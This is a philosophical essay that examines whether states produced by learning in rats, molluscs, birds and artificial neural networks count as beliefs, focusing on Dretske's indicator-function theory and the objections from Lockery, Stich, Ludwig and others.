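# Whether Learned Representations Amount to Beliefs and Desires

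## Dretske's account of belief and what a belief-desire explanation requires

People usually explain what somebody did by citing beliefs and desires. A belief represents the world as being a certain way and can be true or false. A desire is for some state of affairs, which may or may not come about. Philosophers disagree about what a creature needs in order to have either, and about whether the states that simple learning produces in animals are enough. The American philosopher Fred Dretske's influential answer, in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), is that an internal state becomes a belief when learning gives it control over behaviour because of the information it carries. This account seems to fit a rat in a training box as well as a person, and it may also fit an artificial neural network, a computer system that learns by adjusting the connections between many simple units. Critics think the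 account counts too many states as beliefs.

Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, use the example of a man, Fred, who gets up in the living room and walks into the kitchen because he wants a drink and believes he can get one there. The explanation needs both the desire and the belief. Fred would have stayed in his chair or looked somewhere else if he had thought there was nothing to drink in the kitchen, and his belief about the kitchen would have given him no reason to get up if he hadn't wanted a drink.

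A belief-desire explanation cites what the agent wanted and what the agent took to be a way of getting it. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, distinguishes two functions of such an explanation. It identifies a cause, and so explains why this behaviour occurred rather than some other behaviour or none. It also shows what counted in favour of the action from the agent's own point of view, which Donald Davidson called rationalising the action. For example, citing a tap below the kneecap gives the cause of a kick but does not rationalise it.

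Dretske worried about how reasons could help cause behavior. Fred's legs moved because his muscles contracted, and his muscles contracted because nerves sent them electrical impulses. If biology can explain all of these movements, there appears to be nothing left for Fred's reasons to explain. It does not help much to reply that the reasons are brain states with physical effects. Rupert, in *Representation and Mental Representation*, gives the example of an opera singer whose voice breaks a glass. The words she sings have a meaning, but it may have nothing to do with why the glass breaks. Dretske had to show that the content of Fred's belief affects what Fred does, over and above the physical properties of the brain state that has that content.

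### Indication and function

Dretske builds belief out of a relation that has nothing mental about it. Smoke indicates fire. An unusually wide fifth ring in a tree trunk indicates that the tree grew vigorously in its fifth year. In general, a state C indicates a condition F if C occurs only when F holds and this is no coincidence. Stich (1990), in *Building Belief*, puts the dependence as a conditional: if F had not occurred, C would not have occurred either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the same requirement as a probability, which holds relative to certain background conditions:

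P(F | C) = 1

An internal state that stands in this relation to a condition is an indicator of it. The condition doesn't have to cause the indicator, and no law of nature has to connect them. In a neighbourhood where only people press doorbells, a ringing bell indicates that someone is at the door. If squirrels start pressing doorbells too, a ringing bell no longer indicates that a person is there, although nothing about the bell has changed.

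Indication falls well short of belief for two reasons. First, one state normally indicates many things at once. If the tree stood in dry country, the wide ring also indicates a wet year. Second, indication leaves no room for error, whereas beliefs can be false, so a belief cannot simply be an indicator. Suppose that some state of an animal occurs in the presence of cows and sometimes, in bad light, in the presence of horses. As Rupert explains, the state then indicates the whole disjunction, "cow or horse", because that is the narrowest condition whose probability is one when the state occurs.

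Dretske uses the notion of function to explain misrepresentation. The metal strip in a thermostat bends as the temperature changes, so its curvature indicates the temperature. An engineer put the strip in the circuit for that reason, which gives it the function of indicating the temperature. A thing can have a function that it fails to perform. A man's pineal gland has the function of secreting melatonin even if it no longer secretes any, because (on the view of functions that Dretske appears to share) its function depends on what glands of that kind did in the past that led natural selection to preserve them. Dretske therefore proposes that C represents F when C has the function of indicating F. If C later occurs without F, it still has that function but fails to perform it, and this failure is misrepresentation.

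The appeal to function explains how a mental state can misrepresent something. Suppose someone glimpses crumpled paper blowing down a street and sees it as a cat. On a cruder theory, a mental state represents whatever causes it, so the paper is among the things the cat-state represents and the person has made no mistake. If what the state represents depends instead on its function, the person is mistaken, provided that the paper played no part in giving the state that function.

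Under the strict definition, C can acquire a function because it indicates F only if C never occurs without F during the whole period of acquisition. The philosopher Jerry Fodor doubted that real creatures meet this condition often enough. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dretske sometimes wrote as if a looser notion would do, but he never developed one and had earlier argued against loosening the definition. Lockery and Stich describe indication as strong correlation, which is closer to what an animal's senses can provide. Both definitions raise the same question about belief.

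### Recruitment

The thermostat example is of limited help with Fred, because an engineer with her own beliefs and desires gave the strip its function. Dretske needs functions that arise without a designer, and he finds them in learning. The standard illustration is a hungry rat in a box with a light and a bar. Pressing the bar delivers food only while the light is on. The rat's visual system already has a state, C, that indicates that the light is on, but C does not yet help cause pressing. Eventually the rat happens to press the bar while the light is on, and food arrives. Further successes strengthen the connection between C and the pressing movement, M, until C reliably causes M.

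C, rather than one of the rat's many other internal states, got this control because C occurs when the light is on, and the food depended on the light. Had the experimenter made the food available regardless of the light, C would not have come to control the pressing. This process, in which learning makes an indicator cause a movement because of what it indicates, is called recruitment. On Dretske's account, C acquires its function, and with it a genuine meaning, when the fact that it indicates the light helps to explain what it does.

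Recruitment also depends on Dretske's unusual view of behaviour. If an experimenter lifts the rat's paw and drops it on the bar, the paw moves, but the rat has not done anything. For Dretske, real behaviour requires a cause inside the animal (C) to produce the movement (M). He therefore identifies behaviour with the whole process of C causing M, and treats the movement as the product of that process. Asking why the rat presses the bar then means asking why C causes M.

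That question has two readings, and Dretske's defence of reasons depends on separating them. Lockery and Stich describe a house in which the garage door opens whenever the day gets warm. The rise in temperature is the triggering cause. It bends a strip, which closes a circuit, which starts a motor. But one may also ask why the thermostat controls the garage door rather than the furnace or the doorbell. The answer is that someone connected the two, perhaps to cool the house or to let the dog out. This is the structuring cause, which explains why this trigger has this effect. Dretske's later paper *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* uses the example of a computer, where moving the mouse triggers the movement of the cursor, and the hardware and programming are the structuring causes. In the rat, the light triggers the press, and physiologists can in principle trace every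 step from retina to paw. The structuring cause is the history in which C's indicating the light led to C's control of the paw, and Dretske holds that content explains behaviour through its role in this history.

Ludwig objects that C acquires the function of indicating the light too late to explain why C causes M. C has that function only once learning has recruited it, and by then C already causes M. The connection is explained instead by the fact that C used to indicate the light. Dretske replied, in comments on an earlier version of Ludwig's paper, that a state's representational properties still matter to the explanation because they point to the past facts that caused the connection. Ludwig finds this implausible, and asks why anyone would cite those properties when they could mention the past facts directly. He adds that we would explain a man's actions by his reasons even if we were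 convinced that the man had come into existence five minutes ago, with no history of learning. These are serious objections to the claim that content, as such, structures behaviour, but they do not challenge recruitment as a description of what learning does. Even a complete answer to them would not settle whether the recruited state is a belief.

Recruitment seems to happen in real nervous systems. Lockery and Stich compared Dretske's sketch with what neurobiologists knew in the late 1980s, mostly from *Aplysia*. This marine mollusc pulls in its gill when something touches its siphon, a fleshy spout. The siphon has more than twenty sensory neurons, each of which indicates touch in its own patch of skin and connects directly to the motor neurons that withdraw the gill. When experimenters paired activity in one of these sensory neurons with a shock to the tail, that neuron came to produce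 a stronger withdrawal, while an unpaired neuron showed no such gain. Later work traced the change to the synapse between the sensory neuron and the motor neuron.

The mollusc's training was classical conditioning, in which the shock follows a stimulus whatever the animal does, whereas the rat's food depended on its pressing. Learning in the mollusc also strengthened an existing connection instead of creating one. Lockery and Stich argue that neither difference undermines Dretske's account, since in both animals the indicator was recruited because of what it indicates. They are right about this, but the finding supports Dretske's mechanism more than his theory of belief, because if recruitment is all that belief requires, the mollusc has beliefs about its siphon.

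Dretske requires the connection to come from learning, but evolution and engineering also produce indicators that control outputs, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett pressed him on why these should not count. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, mentions the easy reply that without the learning condition, thermostats would count as agents, and so would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. He calls this reply unsatisfying, rightly, because it lists cases Dretske wants to exclude without explaining what learning adds that makes the rat an agent. A somewhat better reply is that a system that learns depends less on what its designer or ancestry built into it.

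### From content to belief

For Dretske, C is now a belief. He adopts F. P. Ramsey and David Armstrong's idea that beliefs are maps "by means of which we steer", and C fits this description because it carries information about the light and the rat steers by it. Lockery and Stich, who doubt that this is enough, use the term "proto-belief", which is useful for the state that simple conditioning produces while it is disputed whether that state is a belief. As they read Dretske, a sea slug's proto-belief and Dretske's belief that there is a beer left in the fridge are much the same kind of thing, and the one major difference is that people have many more such states, which form much richer networks.

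If we grant Dretske that C has some kind of content, and that C came to control the pressing because of what it indicates, is C a belief?

The reason for hesitating is that everything said about C so far would also be true of an indicator-response mapping, in which each indicator triggers a fixed trained response regardless of what else the system represents or wants. Bennett makes a related point about the thermostat in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*. He sees some value in describing it as if it had thoughts, but a single kind of causal chain produces all the behaviour one might describe this way. Once we know that chain, talk of what the thermostat thinks and wants seems to add nothing. Perhaps the trained rat is only a more elaborate case.

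Fred is clearly not such a case, and four requirements come out of comparing him with the rat.

1. A belief has precise content. Fred believes that there is a bottle of beer in the fridge, and this is a different belief from the belief that there is a bottle of ale or stout there. Dretske accepts that his theory must deliver content this specific, as Stich notes. It is less clear that the rat's C represents the light being on, as opposed to, say, the fact that pressing the bar will now produce food, which it indicates just as well.

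2. A belief has an inferential role, meaning that it combines with other states to produce new beliefs, new desires and actions. Fred's belief about the beer sends him to the kitchen when he is thirsty. If he is trying to give up drinking it may send him out for a walk, and if he learns that his brother has just emptied the fridge, he will conclude that the beer has gone. Much of this depends on combinatorial structure, the makeup of a thought from parts that can recur in other thoughts, so that whoever can think that the beer is in the fridge and the milk is on the table can also think that the milk is in the fridge. Here the disagreement with Dretske is over whether a richer network is only more of the same, or whether a state without any such role was never a belief in the first place.

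3. A belief needs a partner state that is really a desire. Dretske has a candidate, since he identifies a desire for a reward with a receptivity to it, a condition of the learner in which that outcome strengthens whatever behaviour led to it. Whether this is wanting something, in the sense in which Fred wants a drink, is a separate question from whether C is a belief, but the rationalising half of the explanation fails if the answer is no.

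4. The agent must use the two together, as end and means. *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?*, another paper by Bennett, states the least that we conjecture when we explain an animal's behaviour by its mind: the animal wants something, and thinks that what it is doing is a way to get it. C does not obviously supply that thought. If C represents only that the light is on, nothing yet mentioned in the rat represents pressing as a way of getting food. A similar difficulty appears over longer stretches of behaviour. *Content, intention, and explanation* argues that even if Dretske's theory accounts for single pieces of behaviour, it still has trouble with sequences that hang together because each step contributes to reaching a goal.

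The same requirements apply to artificial neural networks, whose training resembles the rat's in some ways. A network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength, or weight. In supervised learning, the network produces an output from an input, an algorithm compares the output with the correct answer, and a procedure called backpropagation works out how to shift every weight slightly to reduce the error. Butlin's example is AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that learned in this way to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. Language models begin with a closely related exercise in which the input is a stretch of text and the correct answer is whatever came next, so nobody has to label anything. In reinforcement learning, the network receives no correct answers, only a reward, which is a number that measures how well it is doing. DQN, a system that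 learned to play Atari video games, received the picture on the screen and the changes in its score. For each action a available in a situation s, it estimated the total future reward that would follow, Q(s, a). After each move it shifted the estimate in the direction of R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a), where R is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, a′ is the best action there by current estimates, and γ is a discount on later rewards. Over many repetitions, these updates pass credit for a high score back to the earlier moves that made it possible. Developers of language models commonly add a stage of reward training after text prediction. Such systems seem to meet at least the recruitment requirement easily. Butlin points out that even in AlexNet, which only labels pictures, training tends to preserve the weights through which a pattern of activity that goes with images of pandas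 produces the answer "panda", and it does so because the pattern goes with pandas.

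## Whether a learned indicator's content is precise enough for belief

Training seems to recruit indicators in rats, sea slugs and neural networks. Lockery and Stich argue that the resulting states are still poor models of beliefs because their content is too imprecise. Their argument, which Stich supplemented with more examples a year later, has three premises.

1. Beliefs can distinguish very similar conditions, including conditions that always occur together.
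2. An indicator normally indicates many conditions at once.
3. The notion of function does not single out one of these as the condition that the indicator represents.

If all three are true, a proto-belief lacks the precision of the beliefs that we cite to explain what people do.

Lockery and Stich support the first premise with human examples. Oedipus believed that Jocasta would be a good person for him to marry but did not believe that his mother would be, although Jocasta was his mother. People can believe one claim without believing a logically equivalent one if they haven't noticed the equivalence. They can also have beliefs about things they cannot recognise. Fred may believe that the stone in his wife's ring is a diamond even though he can't tell a diamond from a fake.

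Dretske accepts the second premise. He thinks that function does the narrowing down, so most of the dispute is over the third.

### The light and the butterflies

Stich describes the wiring of the rat's box in more detail than Dretske does. The experimenter closes switch A, which turns on the light and closes switch B, which connects the bar to the food dispenser. The rat's state C therefore indicates that the light is on and that both switches are closed. It also indicates that the lab has electricity, that the city's power grid is working, that the experimenter is in the lab, and that pressing the bar will now produce food. Stich readily grants that C does not have the function of indicating the state of the power grid, but he has no idea how to decide whether its function is to indicate that the light is on or that pressing the bar will produce food.

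The problem also arises outside laboratories. Stich imagines a dog, Fido, whose owner, Clyde, beats him when drunk. Clyde also fumbles with the door lock when drunk, so Fido has learned to hide in the basement when he hears the fumbling. Fido's state indicates the sound, but also that Clyde is drunk, that Clyde is in a nasty mood, and that Fido will get a beating unless he hides.

A belief-desire explanation depends on these differences. Fido's state gives him a reason to hide if it represents that he will get a beating unless he hides, but not if it represents only a sound. Similarly, "pressing the bar will now produce food" is the kind of means-end thought that the rat seemed to lack, while "the light is on" is not a means-end thought.

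The best-known case comes from Dretske. Monarch butterflies store a noxious substance from the milkweed they eat, and a bird that eats one soon learns to avoid monarchs. Viceroy butterflies are harmless but look like monarchs, so the bird avoids them too. Lockery and Stich suppose that while the bird was learning, it also ate a viceroy or two and one monarch that contained no poison. The bird now has a state, C, that makes it avoid anything that looks like a monarch. C correlates with monarchs, with the narrower class of noxious monarchs, and with the wider class of monarchs and viceroys. Which of these does C represent?

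On Dretske's account, C represents the condition whose indication explains why C came to control the behaviour. Only noxious monarchs made the bird ill, so Lockery and Stich conclude that, on this account, C must represent noxious monarchs. They think this is wrong, and use the rat to show why. Suppose the experimenter rewards only some of the rat's presses while the light is on. The rewarded flashes correspond to the noxious monarchs, so C would represent only those flashes. But surely the rat has learned about the light, not about a subclass of its flashes that nothing in the rat can distinguish. Otherwise, they argue, we cannot explain why it keeps pressing when no food comes.

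C does not become a belief either if we take it to represent every flash, on the grounds that every flash sets it off in the same way. By that reasoning, the bird's state represents monarchs and viceroys together, since both set it off in the same way. Lockery and Stich see no limit to this reasoning. C would represent whatever sets it off, and the bird could never be wrong, whereas beliefs can be wrong.

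The argument about persistence is weaker than its proponents suppose. If C represents that this is a flash on which pressing is rewarded, then C misrepresents the unrewarded flashes, and the error explains why the rat presses. People keep putting coins into a broken machine for much the same reason. Dretske could also say that the flash is the triggering cause of each press, and that C's content only has to explain how C came to control pressing. But the rat would still be mistaken oddly often. If half its presses are rewarded, it would be wrong about half the flashes, even after it had learned everything about the light that it could learn in the box.

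The claim that the bird could never be wrong also needs some care. Roche and Sober's *Hypotheses that Attribute False Beliefs* discusses a frog that snaps at both flies and air-gun pellets. Crediting the frog with the belief that something is a fly or a pellet sounds absurd, because this seems to require a concept of each. But one could credit it with believing that there is a dark object in front of it, which is just as broad and requires neither concept. Similarly, the bird might represent only that there is a butterfly of a certain appearance, which is less specific than "monarch" but not indeterminate.

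Roche and Sober also show that natural selection can favour beliefs that are sometimes false over broader beliefs that never are. They compare two frogs. The safe frog has a single state for flies and pellets, is never wrong, and eats both. The risky frog has a separate state for each, sometimes confuses them, and eats only what it takes to be a fly. Let s₁ and s₂ be the probabilities of meeting a fly and a pellet, b the benefit of eating a fly, and c the cost of eating a pellet. Let e₁ be the probability that the risky frog takes a fly for a pellet, and e₂ the probability that it takes a pellet for a fly. The risky frog does better on average when

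c·s₂·(1 − e₂) > b·s₁·e₁

The left side is the harm the risky frog avoids by leaving pellets alone, and the right side is the benefit it loses by leaving flies alone. In one numerical example, pellets are five times as common as flies, and eating a pellet does forty times as much harm as eating a fly does good. The risky frog then does better even if it misidentifies 99 per cent of the pellets and 99 per cent of the flies.

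This gives us a reason to expect false beliefs in creatures that have beliefs, which Roche and Sober take for granted. It doesn't give us a reason to attribute a false belief to the bird, because the bird has only one state, which makes it treat monarchs and viceroys alike, whereas the risky frog has two states that lead to different behaviour.

### Dretske's replies

The choice between the three classes of butterfly arises only if indication means strong correlation, as Lockery and Stich assume. Stich points out that under the strict definition, which allows no exceptions, C does not indicate monarchs in a place with plenty of viceroys, let alone noxious monarchs. It indicates "monarch or viceroy", and it cannot acquire the function of indicating anything narrower. So under this definition, Dretske is left with the reading on which the bird is right about viceroys.

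Stich draws a further problem from this by imagining that the birds live across a state, with many viceroys at one end, none at the other, and a gradual decline in between. C indicates monarchs at the end without viceroys and "monarch or viceroy" at the other end. There seems to be no principled way to say where the change happens. When a bird in the middle avoids a rare viceroy, nothing settles whether it has mistaken the viceroy for a monarch or correctly represented it as "monarch or viceroy".

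According to Richardson (1996), in *Meaning, Functions, and the Promise of Indicator Semantics*, Dretske answered in his "Reply to Reviewers" (1990) that only perfect reliability counts as indication, so a bird has a monarch indicator only where it has no chance of mistaking a viceroy butterfly for a monarch. Richardson objects that a strong wind could carry a viceroy anywhere, so by this standard nothing would indicate anything. If Dretske means only that the chance must be negligible, he has to say how small a chance counts as negligible. Dretske admitted that he had no principled answer and said that the problem "bedevils many areas of philosophy".

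This seems a fair defence against the gradient, since many useful distinctions have vague boundaries but still have clear cases on either side. But it does not help with the Skinner box, where the light, the switches and the availability of food are perfectly correlated, so requiring perfect reliability leaves all of them as candidates for the indicator's content.

Dretske had also considered a related problem about distance. C indicates the light, but it also indicates the pattern that the light makes on the rat's retina. His example was a kind of bacterium that carries tiny magnets, which guide it towards magnetic north and so down into sediment with little oxygen. We can say that the magnets' function is to indicate low oxygen, or that it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. If someone uses a bar magnet to lure the bacteria upwards to their death, the magnets misrepresent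 something only under the first description.

In 1986 Dretske proposed that learning allows an animal's internal state to represent a distant condition rather than the nearby signs of it. An animal that can learn keeps finding new signs of the same condition, so there is no fixed list of signs for the state to represent instead. The philosopher Barry Loewer replied that the list is complete once the animal dies, because it then stops learning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the proposal seems to rule out misrepresentation by senses that work without learning. Dretske later stopped treating learning as necessary for content, though he still required it for content that explains behaviour.

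The idea suggests how a rat's history could narrow the content of its state. If the rat had learned to enter the same state in response to a tone or a smell that also meant food was available, "pressing will now produce food" would fit the state better than "the light is on", but a rat trained with one light has no such history.

### Other theories of function

Dretske never defined function, which is part of Stich's complaint. Philosophers who have tried to define it deny the third premise. Most of them tie function to past selection, as in the case of the pineal gland. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped our ancestors survive, so the noise is not part of their function. This rules out mere accompaniments but not every rival, because a frog gets fed *by* detecting small, dark, moving things. The prey's appearance and its food value both helped preserve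 the frog's detector, just as the light and the food both helped train the rat.

Ruth Millikan looks at the system that uses a representation and asks what had to be true for that use to succeed in the past. On her theory, the frog's state therefore represents frog food. Extended to learning, her approach suggests that the rat's state represents that pressing will produce food, and that the bird's state represents something noxious, so the bird is wrong about viceroys.

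On Karen Neander's theory, the frog's state represents something small, dark and moving. The frog's visual system does not respond to nutritional value, so selection cannot have favoured it for doing so. By the same reasoning, the rat's state would represent the light and the bird's a butterfly of a certain appearance. The bird is then right about viceroys but could still be wrong about other things. A frog with brain damage will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own limbs, and on Neander's theory it misrepresents them. This answers the claim that a state which represents what sets it off can never be wrong, because what sets it off today may not be what selection or learning shaped it to respond to.

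Function can fix a fairly precise content once a theory specifies which part of the history matters, but two well-developed theories fix different contents. Paul Pietroski invented a case against Millikan's choice. In his example, creatures called kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them an internal state that red things trigger. These kimu enjoy the sight of red, so they climb a hill every morning to see the sunrise. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory, the state represents the absence of snorf, not red. Yet a kimu with the mutation may never have seen a snorf, and would walk into a group of them to look at a red flag.

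Millikan accepts this result. Carolyn Price defends it by arguing that avoiding predators is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing a sunrise. But wanting to see a sunrise is reason enough, and it also explains why the kimu would walk up to the flag. The same doubt applies to the rat. The content "pressing will now produce food" would make sense of its behaviour, but a theory that assigns this content because of past benefits does not show that the rat grasps the connection between pressing and food. Neander's reading avoids this problem only by giving up the content that would make sense of pressing. She offers it as an account of sensory and perceptual representations, not of beliefs.

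One can also deny the first premise and hold that belief content is itself coarse. Fodor argued that selection could never favour a response to triangles without equally favouring a response to three-sided figures, although we can think about either without the other. One answer is that being a triangle and being a three-sided figure are the same property, and the two thoughts represent it differently, perhaps because one of them contains the concept of an angle. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker has defended a more general view, on which the content of a belief is the set of possible situations in which it would be true. Logically equivalent beliefs then have the same content, so a theory of function doesn't need to separate them.

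Treating contents as coarse, so that two contents differ only if one could be true while the other is false, may resolve the triangle case but not the butterfly case. If there were a viceroy and no monarch, "there is a monarch or a viceroy" would be true and "there is a monarch" would be false. The light could also be on while the food dispenser is broken. Even coarse contents therefore distinguish between the alternatives in dispute.

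### No belief, or an imprecise one

Some philosophers accept that simple states have indeterminate content, and Dennett sees no problem in this. David Papineau thinks that content is indeterminate in creatures without a belief-desire psychology, so indeterminate content would be a sign that a creature has no beliefs. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is not obvious which creatures lack such a psychology, since even frogs have some states that carry information and others that motivate them.

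Stich (1979), in *Do Animals Have Beliefs?*, had already asked whether a state can be a belief if we cannot say what its content is. Suppose a dog watches its owner bury a meaty bone and then digs it up. It seems natural to say the dog believes there is a bone in the yard, but the dog doesn't know what bones are and would treat a well-made plastic one the same way. David Armstrong thought animal psychologists might eventually discover the exact content. Stich replied that even a complete list of the shapes, textures and chemicals that set off the dog's reaction would not help, because the dog doesn't have beliefs about organic chemistry either. He held that we can say what somebody believes only if that person shares many of our other beliefs.

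In Stich's view, we ordinarily think of beliefs as states that interact with perceptions, desires and one another in a characteristic way, and that have contents we can state. In most people these two features go together. If we count a state with only the first feature as a belief, we have to accept beliefs that we cannot call true or false. If we refuse, then whether a creature has beliefs depends on how closely it resembles us, and scientists of the distant future might have none. Stich agreed with his young son, who said of animals' having beliefs, "A little bit they do. And a little bit they don't," and concluded that the question has no answer.

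The dog's state may have a definite content that no English sentence captures, whereas we can easily state the candidate contents of the rat's state, but nothing seems to determine which one is correct. This imprecision does not rule out belief either. A child who has never heard of viceroys may call every orange and black butterfly a monarch. It might be hard to say whether she believes that the insect in front of her is a monarch or only that it is one of *those* butterflies, but nobody would conclude that she has no belief about it. Lockery and Stich wrote that the animal model throws light on "beliefs of only the crudest sort". Their argument shows that a proto-belief is a poor model of Fred's belief about the beer, but it does not show that a proto-belief is no belief at all.

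The larger difficulty comes from what Lockery and Stich concede to Dretske. They grant that conditioning in *Aplysia* fits his scheme well, and that an animal's history of learning explains something its circuitry does not, such as why one hungry bird avoids viceroys and another of its species eats them. They call this explanation "quasi-intentional" and leave to further research whether belief and misrepresentation help explain animal behaviour.

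The explanation of the bird's behaviour succeeds without settling whether C represents monarchs, noxious monarchs or butterflies of a certain appearance. But if we change what Fred believes about where the beer is, we no longer understand why he went to the kitchen. The difference seems to come from Fred's other beliefs. He cannot recognise diamonds any better than the bird can recognise monarchs, but he can believe that the stone is a diamond because he also believes, for instance, that a jeweller could check and that a fake would be worth much less.

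## How beliefs combine, and why one belief can lead to many actions

Fred's belief about the beer combines with his other states, and its parts recur in his other thoughts. A creature could have states with only one of these features, and it is not obvious that training gives the rat's state C either one.

### The plasticity of behaviour

Ludwig asks what a man will do when he comes to believe that you have insulted him. If he is timid, he may do nothing. If he is easily angered, he may insult you back, hit you, or start planning your public embarrassment. He may react one way this week and another way next week, because his other beliefs, his desires and his habits keep changing. Someone who knows only that he believes you have insulted him cannot predict anything about his behaviour. Ludwig calls this the plasticity of behaviour and bases an objection to Dretske on it:

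1. On Dretske's account, C's content helps to explain behaviour because C acquired it in the course of coming to cause a particular movement, M.
2. A belief has no particular movement as its effect. What it causes depends on the agent's other states, and the list of possible effects is open-ended.
3. If C later causes a different movement, M′, the history that connected C to M does not explain why.
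4. The account therefore leaves out most of the behaviour that people explain by citing a belief.

Describing the behaviour more broadly does not help. "Tying one's shoes" covers many different finger movements, but no similar description covers everything a belief about an insult might lead to. Defining the output as "whatever a belief with this content causes" would make it always the same, but it would then make no sense to say that learning recruited the belief to produce that particular kind of behaviour.

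Ludwig's objection is to Dretske's explanation of action, but it also bears on whether C is a belief. If the light always makes the trained rat press, C looks like part of an indicator-response mapping. If C sometimes leads to something else, recruitment does not explain why. A real rat may ignore the light when it has just eaten its fill, so its response isn't completely fixed, but the case of the insult involves far more than a single dependence of this kind.

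In *Are Reasons Causes?*, McGinn uses the same fact to raise a more radical doubt. When two people lift a heavy object, each contributes some of the force. Beliefs and desires don't seem to work like this, because neither has any definite effect on the muscles without the other. McGinn asks how two things that are each impotent could produce an action together, and suggests that this would be unlike any other causation in nature. But it doesn't seem so rare. A bank's deposit box may need two keys, and turning only one leaves the door shut. Still, McGinn's point makes C look odd, because training attaches a movement to C, whereas a belief alone has none attached to it.

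### Recruiting a state for a role

Ludwig considers how a defender of Dretske might revise the account to say that learning recruits C for a role in producing behaviour, where the movement C causes depends on the creature's other states. We would then explain a new action by explaining why the creature is built so that C, combined with the other states it is in, causes that movement.

Ludwig doubts that reinforcement could achieve this. Dretske bases the rat's desire on its receptivity to food. On the revised account, that receptivity would have to be a tendency to give C a whole role, including effects that C never had during training. The effects C should have depend on what C and the other states represent. But the tendency is sensitive only to what reaches the animal's senses, such as the taste of a food pellet, and the pellet reinforces behaviour whatever distant condition C indicates.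 Ludwig finds it puzzling how this tendency could fit C's role to C's content.

This argument seems to rule out too much. The taste of the pellet carries no trace of the light either, so the same reasoning would imply that C could not have come to control the pressing, which it did. A process can select states for their relation to distant things without detecting that relation, as long as success depends on it. If an animal's success depended on several of its states working well together, reinforcement could in principle favour states that did. Whether the training of neural networks does this is an empirical question.

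The number of combinations is a more serious difficulty. Suppose an experimenter trains a rat to press the bar when the light is on without a tone, and to pull a chain when the light and tone are on together. Ordinary reinforcement has now given C different effects in different circumstances, but the rat needed separate training for each combination. If n other states matter to what C should cause, and each can be present or absent, there are 2ⁿ combinations. Ten such states give 1,024 combinations and twenty give over a million, so no animal could be trained on all of them. The man who thinks you have insulted him has probably never been in exactly this state of mind before, yet he still does something that makes sense given what he believes and wants.

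It is also easy to build something whose responses depend on its other states. Bennett discusses a vending machine, an example familiar from the philosopher Ned Block's work. In one version, the machine sells a drink for ten cents. A nickel moves it from its starting state to a second state, S2, and another nickel then makes it deliver the drink. The same coin has different effects in the two states, and one might jokingly say that in S2 the machine wants a nickel. Bennett replies that nothing the machine does is done because it "thinks" this will bring it a nickel, so it lacks the most basic part of having a goal-directed mind. A rat with a long list of trained combinations might not differ in kind from this machine.

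### Dretske on interacting reasons

Dretske knew that reasons interact, and the last chapter of *Explaining Behavior* deals with how they do so. Another philosopher, Andrew Melnyk, objected that Dretske's account could not be extended to novel behaviour. In his reply, *How Reasons Explain Behaviour*, Dretske (1996) admitted that he had not extended it but denied that this was impossible, and he said that the last chapter was about exactly how to extend it. Presumably he thought that the chapter showed how an extension could go, without working one out in full.

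The most natural extension separates how a state gets its content from what the state does later. Suppose a dog, Fido, hides in the basement when he hears his drunken owner fumbling with the lock. He has separately learned that the basement door is shut whenever the washing machine is running. One evening he hears both sounds at once and goes to the attic, where he has never hidden before. The states associated with the two sounds got their content from different histories of learning. Together, these histories help explain why Fido goes to the attic, even though neither included that movement.

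If something like this is right, the third step of Ludwig's argument is too hasty. The history that connected the fumbling with the basement does help explain why Fido went to the attic, because it gave his state the content that made hiding sensible.

What Fido does then depends on how the two states combine. They might pull in opposite directions, so that the fumbling draws him towards the basement, the washing machine holds him back, and he dithers in the hall. Two trained tendencies are enough to explain dithering, but not going to the attic, because no trained tendency leads there. Going to the attic makes sense only given what the two states represent and Fido's desire to stay out of reach. So something in Fido must combine the states according to what they represent, and recruitment as Dretske describes it does not supply this.

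Dretske could say that evolution or some richer kind of learning supplies it. Nothing in his account rules this out, so he may well have been right that the account can be extended. But the extension helps only with creatures that can combine their states. It gives us no new reason to call C a belief in a rat that can do nothing with C except press. Dretske might answer that beliefs must exist before they can be combined, and that Fido's states were already beliefs when each had only one effect. This answer assumes that a state with content and some control over behaviour is a belief, which is the point in dispute.

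Rupert is sympathetic to Dretske but gives interaction a larger role. On his view, a unit that carries information and helps to guide behaviour is a mental representation only if it belongs to an architecture whose interacting parts explain intelligent behaviour. It must also get its role from distinctively cognitive kinds of processing. His examples include backpropagation and a process that forms a single, possibly more flexible rule to replace a chain of rules that the system has often used together on similar problems. Rupert is concerned with the representations that cognitive science needs and sets aside everyday talk of beliefs, so we cannot use his conditions to decide whether C is a belief. They do suggest that even someone who builds on Dretske may require more than recruitment.

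A similar problem comes up with behaviour that takes time. *Content, intention, and explanation* distinguishes two ways in which a sequence of actions can be coordinated. In chaining, the fit between the creature's internal structure and the structure of its surroundings guarantees the right order. For example, a rat might pull a chain that turns on a light, press a bar because the light is on, and go to the food tray because pressing the bar makes the tray click. Each step changes the box in a way that triggers the next, so nothing in the rat has to represent the whole sequence, and three separate recruitments would explain the behaviour.

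Other sequences of actions make sense only on the assumption that the agent will reach some goal. A woman who expects to buy a house in the spring gives notice on her flat in the winter. Giving notice does not help her buy the house, and a house she does not yet own cannot trigger the action. To explain what she does, we have to connect her belief about the spring with her decision about the flat. As in Fido's case, Dretske's account needs a way for states to combine that goes beyond what training attached to each of them.

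### Beliefs and subdoxastic states

A state can have ordinary content, and can even help to produce beliefs, without being a belief. Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, calls such states subdoxastic, from the Greek word for belief. Most people can tell at once whether a sentence of their own language is grammatical, but they cannot say how they know. Their judgement plausibly depends on states that store information about the grammar of the language. Stich thinks it is intuitively obvious that these states are not beliefs.

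A second example comes from Bela Julesz's experiments on depth. Julesz filled a grid of 100 by 100 cells with a random pattern of black and white dots and showed one copy to each eye. When the copies were identical, the viewer saw no depth. When he shifted part of one copy sideways, that part appeared in front of or behind the rest, depending on the direction of the shift. Viewers believed that some of the dots looked nearer but could not say why. Their visual systems must have registered the small differences between the two images, and the states that registered them are subdoxastic.

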